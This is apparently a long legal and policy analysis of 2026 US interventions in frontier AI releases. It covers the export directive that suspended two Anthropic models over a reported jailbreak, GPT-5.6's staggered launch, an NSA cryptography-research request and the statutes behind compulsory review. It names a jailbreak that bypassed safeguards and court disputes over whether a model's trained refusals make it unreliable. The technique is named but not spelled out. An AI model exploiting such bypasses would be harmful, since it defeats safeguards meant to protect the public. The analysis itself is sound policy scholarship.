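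The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

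Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Reuters obtained the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The two accounts are consistent if Lutnick described the users he feared but not the flaw. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis.

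Commerce signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the President. It cites a Politico list of those who weighed in:

- Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross;
- Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls;
- White House staff secretary Will Scharf, deputy chief of staff Richard Walters and policy assistant Walker Barrett.

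In this case, a Cabinet secretary's attention mattered more than a formal role in the order. Neither the NSA Director nor the head of CISA is on the list, although the order makes one the decision-maker and the other an adviser. Either may have given advice that reporters did not learn about. CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect, though its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) objected that Commerce had claimed broad authority over access to models when the order gave it only a consultative role.

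### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon technique's results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, though Anthropic considers each of them less capable than Fable. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the directive did almost nothing to limit attackers, who could have used a different model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but other testers could check it once they had the Amazon report.

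On the Monday after the shutdown, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But according to Transformer, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, the White House economic adviser who had helped soften the June order, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Bessent thus received Amazon's complaint, joined the talks on how to respond and pressed for the models' return, although the order gave him no role in the determination.

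Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The judgement became public through Anthropic, which benefits from it, because the White House had by then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought well even of the earlier safeguards, whose failure had led to the controls.

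Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

When it announced the return, Anthropic also promised to:

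- give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and supply computing power for its tests;
- help write a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials had no such agreed scale on June 12, which made it harder to tell a minor flaw from an emergency.

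The episode gave developers little reason to cooperate early. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch and still had to withdraw the model three days afterwards. Dozens of prominent security specialists warned that the directive could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Axios that the directive set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Defenders routinely look for flaws in codebases, so a rule against any model that does this would cover many useful products.

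It is harder to establish whether the government singled Anthropic out. The directive covered only Anthropic's models, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The Brennan Center noted that the restrictions raised questions about a link to that dispute, but allies of the administration denied any link. Not all government policy toward the company was hostile. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA had obtained exceptions that let it use Mythos despite the Pentagon dispute. The Amazon report and Amodei's reported refusal explain the directive's timing without revenge as a motive, but not why Commerce acted only against Fable if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

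### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before releasing it, and chief executive Sam Altman held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 24, Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, The Information reported. The request followed concerns at the offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

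The preview opened on June 26 to about 20 companies. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. But Axios reported that the government had approved the companies, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that customers needed clearance before they could use the model. TechSpot described case-by-case approval under unclear criteria. The difference matters because approval would have let officials pick winners, the risk that Frazier and Rozenshtein see in the order.

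CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI announced late that night that GPT-5.6 would be available on Thursday, July 9. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirmed the broad release that day, thirteen days after the preview began.

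A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide on timing and scope. OpenAI could legally have released the model to everyone on June 26, which Altman wrote had been the plan. He called the limited preview "bad news" but, according to one person who heard him speak to staff, thought that going along with the request was the best way to get the model to the wider public quickly. OpenAI could have reached that conclusion without being threatened, particularly because its main rival's newest models had been offline for twelve days.

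Axios reports that CAISI did the testing, while Transformer considers CAISI peripheral to both the delay and the approval. Both can be true, because officials outside CAISI could have made the decision using its test results.

The timing of the GPT-5.6 release also resembled the unfinished framework. The government had the model for about a month, and selected partners then had it for two weeks before the public release. OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic because it knew in advance that it might have to stagger the launch, and it did not expect severe restrictions. But it had neither an end date for the limit nor a test result that would lift it. The same uncertainty would probably have cost a company more if it could not keep engineers in Washington or send its chief executive to the White House.

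### Releases after August

Three sources connected with the order leaked some details of the unpublished August framework to Axios, and The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarised them. The framework applies to closed frontier models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps, and exempts open-source ones. Developers place a model in a secure environment for the review, and their own employees face limits on using it during the 30 days.

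If that account is accurate, the framework covers more of a company's internal work than the order's wording suggests, because developers normally use a new model in their own research before releasing it. The exemption for open models also excludes from review the models that cannot be recalled after publication. The exemption is partly practical, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would not take part. But an American company choosing between an open and a closed release would face a review only for the closed one, which it could still correct after release.

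As far as the public record shows, OpenAI itself decided to delay GPT-6 Astra in August. Much less is public about other reviews. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and occasionally slows them. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

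VandeHei doesn't name the models or give dates, so his report doesn't show whether the government held up Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. The models he says the government pulled back may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even so, if the government rejected any unreleased model, that would be hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance in July that companies alone decide whether to release their models. It would also mean that the NSA had in practice gained a power that the order's text does not give it.

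### The request to pause cryptography research

By December the government was trying to influence work that might never become a product. VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies did.

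HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays reports of a narrower request, in which the NSA wanted the two companies to confine such research to small, defined teams that would coordinate closely with the agency. Under that version, the work could continue and the NSA would be well placed to steer it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery behind the request was new and valid.

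In advice published on December 2, the NSA told agencies with national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had anticipated.

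OpenAI and Anthropic issued their own joint statement on December 5. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they announced no pause. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

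Of the three cases, the encryption case had the most suitable agency in charge. The NSA understands code-breaking better than any other agency, and it worked publicly with two of the bodies that the June order tells the NSA Director to consult. VandeHei calls the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking", though he describes a secret regulatory regime in the same article. The companies brought the findings to the government themselves, and publishing the details early could have helped attackers.

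The order, however, gives the NSA no authority over research, and no reported rule sets how long a pause should last or what would end it. The request also went to companies that had disclosed their progress, while a developer that kept quiet or a laboratory in another country would not have been asked to pause and could have continued. If such requests became the usual response, companies might wait longer before reporting the next discovery, though OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported this one promptly.

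### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these interventions add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He says the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. He thinks the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI had certainly taken note of them when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. When Trump signed the order, an author at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. On June 26, the same author declared the prediction correct.

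The White House replies that the order rules out licensing, but the wording is narrower: "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. That clause limits what officials can do under section 3. It does not mention the export powers that Commerce used ten days later, so developers could still face something like a licence even if the order itself does not authorize one.

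A better test is what happens when a developer refuses. The only publicly reported refusal is Anthropic's, and Commerce responded with a binding directive. This supports Conner, but one case, involving a company already at odds with the Pentagon, is weak evidence of a general rule. Fable was also already on the market with a known bypass, whereas a licensing system mainly controls products that have not yet gone on sale. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to licensing in that respect, but it is weaker evidence of compulsion because OpenAI agreed to the request. Lutnick weakened the White House's position when he wrote, in a post quoted by the Miami Herald, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

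The administration had serious reasons to move quickly in June. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, whose performance in government tests had alarmed officials, and only Fable's safeguards limited the public's access to them. On June 12 nobody outside a few organisations knew whether the Amazon technique was an isolated trick or the start of a much wider jailbreak. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, and the order's framework was still seven weeks away. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

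Those facts justify a short suspension better than they justify what Commerce did. A halt of several days would have given testers time to try the technique on weaker models and look for broader versions of it. The directive instead lasted eighteen days, shut out allied defenders as well as hostile spies, and came with no public explanation or stated condition for lifting it. Anthropic objected mostly to this lack of process. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with transparent and fair procedures.

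The Foundation for American Innovation piece makes the related complaint that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. An ordinary licensing agency publishes its criteria and tells applicants why they failed. In June, developers had the delay and uncertainty of licensing without those protections. Politico, as quoted in Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, called this an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape". The August framework may have supplied some criteria, but only to the companies that have seen it.

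Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the President's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But while the government publishes neither its criteria nor its decisions, an organisation it rejected would find it very hard to prove that the reason was political.

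## What existing law allows without Congress

The informal requests of 2026 worked only as long as developers agreed to them. A president can direct federal agencies but needs a statute to compel a private company to act. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

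Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system with no plausible statute behind it, and Executive Order 14409 cites no such statute. But the order's text in the Federal Register preserves every power the law already gives a department, including Commerce's power over exports.

Compulsory review would require the power to demand information about a model, obtain the model for testing, and delay its release or limit who uses it. No existing statute clearly grants all of these powers.

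| Source of power | Who holds it | What it could compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The President, who delegates it | Reports on models; perhaps priority for government orders | Most powers expire unless Congress renews them |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce | A licence before foreigners get a model | Using a hosted model may not be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President, mostly through Treasury and Commerce | An end to dealings with foreigners | Exempts informational materials |
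| Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws | Defense Secretary | Exclusion from the Pentagon's national security systems | Requires a risk of sabotage by an adversary |
| Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain act | Heads of agencies | Exclusion from an agency's technology purchases | Affects government business only |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. One part lets the President require companies to fill defence orders before other orders. Another lets the government demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can meet defence needs.

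Biden's 2023 order relied on the government's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. Critics thought a law for surveying factories was a poor basis for continuing oversight of software. The best counterargument was that the government could not plan to use AI in defence without knowing what the leading models could do and how well their owners guarded them. Officials cannot use this power to stop a model's release.

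Priority orders under the Defense Production Act might go further, and a department could try to use one to get a model early for testing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February 24 meeting at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to compel it to supply its Claude models without restrictions. But Commerce's rules allow a company to reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that this includes a model it has not released.

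Most of the Act's powers are temporary. A 2018 law renewed them until September 30, 2025, so any use of them now depends on a later extension. Hegseth assumed they were still in force when he made his threat. CFIUS, the foreign-investment committee, gets its powers from the same Act, but those do not expire.

### Export licences for a single company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Commerce normally publishes a list of controlled items. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers that might help develop weapons of mass destruction.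 The June letter to Anthropic instead covered foreign nationals everywhere, and models that no export rule had restricted.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter's restrictions poorly matched their stated legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restrictions to almost everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

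Lutnick also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It covers technologies that Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies have identified through a joint process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none. He may be right about the military-intelligence rule, but his answer is harder to reconcile with the joint process in the emerging-technology provision.

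Some export lawyers defend the directive. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the view that the system worked as designed. On this view, if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners a cyber weapon, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That reasoning supports issuing the directive quickly more than it supports applying it to every foreigner.

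Commerce could reach frontier models more methodically by putting them on its public control list. The Biden administration did this in January 2025 for the weights of the largest closed models, but Commerce announced that May that it would rescind the rule. A new listing could make testing a condition of a licence, which is probably the closest existing law comes to compulsory review. The listing would in theory affect only foreigners' access, but a developer that employs foreign researchers and cannot sort its users by nationality would need the licence to operate normally.

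Commerce has already used export law to decide which customers can have access to a model. In a letter of June 26, it found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners" and attached a list of them, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The June order's voluntary framework uses the same phrase.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

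Commerce's authority depends on whether anything has been exported. When someone in Paris types a question into Fable, they receive an answer, but the model stays on a server. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the framework at least plausible on its face and separates three things Commerce might be trying to control.

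The weights fit best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needs to fix a security problem.

Export rules apply less clearly to the model's answers. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include working instructions for a cyber weapon. Giving a user those instructions would clearly be a release. But the June letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

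The directive had to rest on mere access, which is the weakest basis. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It would probably reply that foreign laboratories can use mere access for distillation, as Anthropic itself has often warned. The Harvard essay answers that giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of ordinary software is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

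That comparison is persuasive when applied to foreigners inside the country. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending runnable software overseas does count as an export. For those users, the stronger argument is that the developer sends only answers and not the software itself.

In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that current law does not clearly cover it. Legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt, though. A broad reading of current law would also burden the developer's customers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies might need controls on any internal tool or automated agent that passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

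Even if access counts as an export, Commerce has to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. The first is to restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The second is to restrict any model that has the sensitive ability, on the ground that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. The provision on emerging technologies is closer to the first, since it directs officials to consider development in other countries and whether a control would limit the technology's spread.

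### Challenging an export directive

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public comment on many rules and lets people sue over arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted Commerce's export functions from nearly all of it. A company can still argue that Commerce went beyond the export statute altogether or violated the Constitution, but it usually cannot win by showing that the department reasoned badly.

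One customer, Legion LegalTech, had built its platform on Fable and sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded both the export statute and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked a judge in Washington to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. A week later Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it. Controls lifted this quickly are hard to test in court, and Commerce could send a similar letter at any time.

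### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury runs most of the resulting sanctions, including those that bar American companies from providing some cloud-based services to Russia. It therefore has a better precedent than Commerce for regulating remote access.

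Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act for its other main duty, which would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Congress barred the President from using the Act to regulate "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, whose users exchange videos. Legion made a similar argument about Fable, and the Harvard essay treats it as arguable. The Treasury could reply that the exemption protects materials that already exist, whereas a model composes its answer after the user asks. A court would have to decide whether an explanation of a historical event, for example, loses protection because a model generated it on request.

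The Act also fits a targeted ban better than a testing programme. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of Commerce's letter, and the Act doesn't cover a release to Americans alone. Trump could invoke the emergency he declared in 2019 over foreign threats to American information technology. But he designed that order to keep risky foreign products out of the country, and a ban on sending American models abroad would reverse that purpose.

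### Buying power and supply-chain exclusions

The government has more freedom as a customer, because it can decide which AI models to buy and test them first. According to the California court's order, the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before the department uses it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. Trump could tell agencies to buy only from developers that also give CAISI or the NSA early access to their public models.

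A developer could refuse and give up the sales. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and a company of its size could survive losing that. Anthropic estimated that the cost would reach several billion dollars in 2026 if defence contractors also had to stop working with it. The government's leverage therefore depends on how far it can extend an exclusion beyond its own contracts.

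Hegseth tested this after Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company accepted most of the department's terms but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes Anthropic as the first American company to receive such a designation publicly.

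### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims about section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that openly disputes contract terms.

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence had to provide a risk assessment, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it. A day after the designation,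 Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the administration. She also found that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had not seriously considered milder measures. She set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

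Two parts of the ruling show how the rule from *Youngstown* applies. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, because she thought the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, although the order was unlawful as retaliation.

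### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that the company's good motives did not matter and accepted that Hegseth could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system.

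Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deception or subversion because it follows words such as "sabotage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, in her view, under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's terms or risk being designated a national security threat.

The different wording explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the judges disagreed about speech. Lin saw retaliation for criticism, while Katsas saw a contract dispute and noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety. The judges also weighed Claude's refusals differently. The majority counted them as evidence that the model might fail in a crisis, whereas Lin had discounted an episode at the Centers for Disease Control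 and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

Henderson's worry applies to every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review analysis adds that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay might qualify as a risk too. The rulings also leave developers with conflicting signals about safeguards. In 2026 Commerce restricted an Anthropic model because its safeguards seemed too weak, while the Pentagon excluded the company because its restrictions were too strong.

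Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. An interagency review could extend the section 4713 exclusion to the civilian government.

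### Major questions and the end of deference

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political importance. This "major questions" doctrine is an obvious basis for challenging a licensing system for frontier AI. If Commerce based such a system on the word "release", it would be using a term written for blueprints and source code to control a service with hundreds of millions of users.

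The government's best argument against applying the major questions doctrine is that Congress writes national security laws broadly because it cannot foresee every threat. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the doctrine should not apply to national security. But in February 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, and three of the six justices relied on the doctrine. Courts may therefore read a law narrowly even when the government cites an emergency or a foreign threat. A letter about two models might survive a challenge that would defeat a permanent system for the whole industry, because the letter looks less like a new national policy.

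*Loper Bright* (2024) also ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what "export" means. Courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations, so Commerce could rely on the detailed definition of "release" in its regulations, though its explanation from 2016 weakens that argument. Commerce could also point out that *Loper Bright* rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which export decisions are largely exempt.

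The government may still win even though courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. The majority in the Anthropic case thought the plain meaning of "manipulate" was broad enough to support the government's position.

### Weights, answers and free speech

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claims about national security. A developer could argue that a ban on releasing a model is also a prior restraint.

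The closest precedents come from researchers' challenges in the 1990s to export controls on encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government can still regulate code, and judges are more likely to uphold a rule aimed at what a program does than one aimed at what its author wants to say.

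On that approach, weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because researchers study them but nobody reads billions of numbers to follow an argument. A model's answers have a stronger claim, since people read them and the Constitution also protects the right to receive information. A working exploit is closer to a tool than an opinion, so an order limited to exploits would be easier to defend than the June directive, which also cut off help with essays and tax forms.

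Testing alone raises fewer First Amendment problems, because a developer that must share a model can still publish it. A compulsory waiting period is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short deadline for the censor's decision and quick access to a judge. A 30-day review that ended automatically would come closer to meeting that standard than an open-ended one.

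Officials' legal position would be weakest if they used a review to control what a model says about politics. The Center for American Progress fears that they could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. Such a demand would almost certainly be unconstitutional, but a developer that wanted its next model approved might not report it.

Export rules exempt published software, which avoids part of this conflict. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to licensing. So a developer that publishes its weights may have more legal protection than one that keeps them on its own servers.

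### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts first decide whether the government has taken either, then weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's reasons for acting as it did. A "covered" label under the voluntary framework does not by itself deprive a developer of any legal right, so a challenge to the label alone would probably fail. If Commerce stopped foreign sales because a model had crossed the NSA's secret threshold, the developer would have a much better case.

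On August 18, the appeals court in Washington ruled in a case about Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". It held that, without a specific need for urgency, the government must warn the company, share its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before deciding. Lin relied on that ruling nine days later. In September, the same court accepted that Anthropic could be given a hearing after the Pentagon had acted, because it thought the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

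The September majority also thought that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had refused to assume this, and the facts of her case support her, because the main fear expressed in the memorandum rested on a mistake about how deployed models work that Anthropic could have corrected quickly. Such mistakes are likely when officials judge a new technology under pressure.

Secret criteria make the problem worse because the public cannot comment on the threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. In June, Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's letter, according to Gizmodo.

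The government could give reasons without publishing its benchmark by telling the developer which ability caused concern, roughly how the model performed and what change would satisfy the testers. A judge could examine the classified tasks in private. In an emergency, officials could restrict a model first and hold the hearing within days. Courts already allow roughly this when the Treasury freezes the assets of a suspected terrorist group.

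### How the statute decides who is in charge

The NSA Director decides which models are covered, but none of these statutes gives him power over a developer that refuses to cooperate. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies but not to AI companies. Commerce has the strongest power over a model's release.

If the NSA found that an unreleased model could break into bank networks and the developer refused to delay its release, the NSA Director would have to persuade another official to act. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could require a licence for foreign users. The Treasury Secretary could restrict dealings with foreigners if Trump had declared a suitable emergency. Defense Secretary Hegseth could exclude the developer from Pentagon systems, but that would not protect the banks. None of them has clear authority to stop a release limited to Americans.

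The choice of statute also determines the procedure and the court. A company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Challenges under section 3252 begin in an ordinary trial court, and export decisions are largely exempt from review for poor reasoning. An administration that wants to act quickly and with little scrutiny therefore has good reason to choose export law, even when the danger has little to do with foreigners.

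Trump could fix part of this without Congress, because he can direct executive departments. He could order Commerce to consult the NSA and CAISI before it restricts a model. He could also have them publish the standard that Hoefer says is missing, stating which test results lead to which restrictions.

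## What the bills in Congress would do

The main proposals in Congress would give Commerce, the NSA, Homeland Security or the Energy Department the power to test a model or hold it back. They also differ on whether officials should examine a model before release or act only after something goes wrong. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, so the designs matter more than the exact wording.

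### Six proposals on five points

Four of the six proposals are bills. Senator Maria Cantwell's principles have no legislative text yet, and Anthropic has circulated its draft bill privately.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who designates | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
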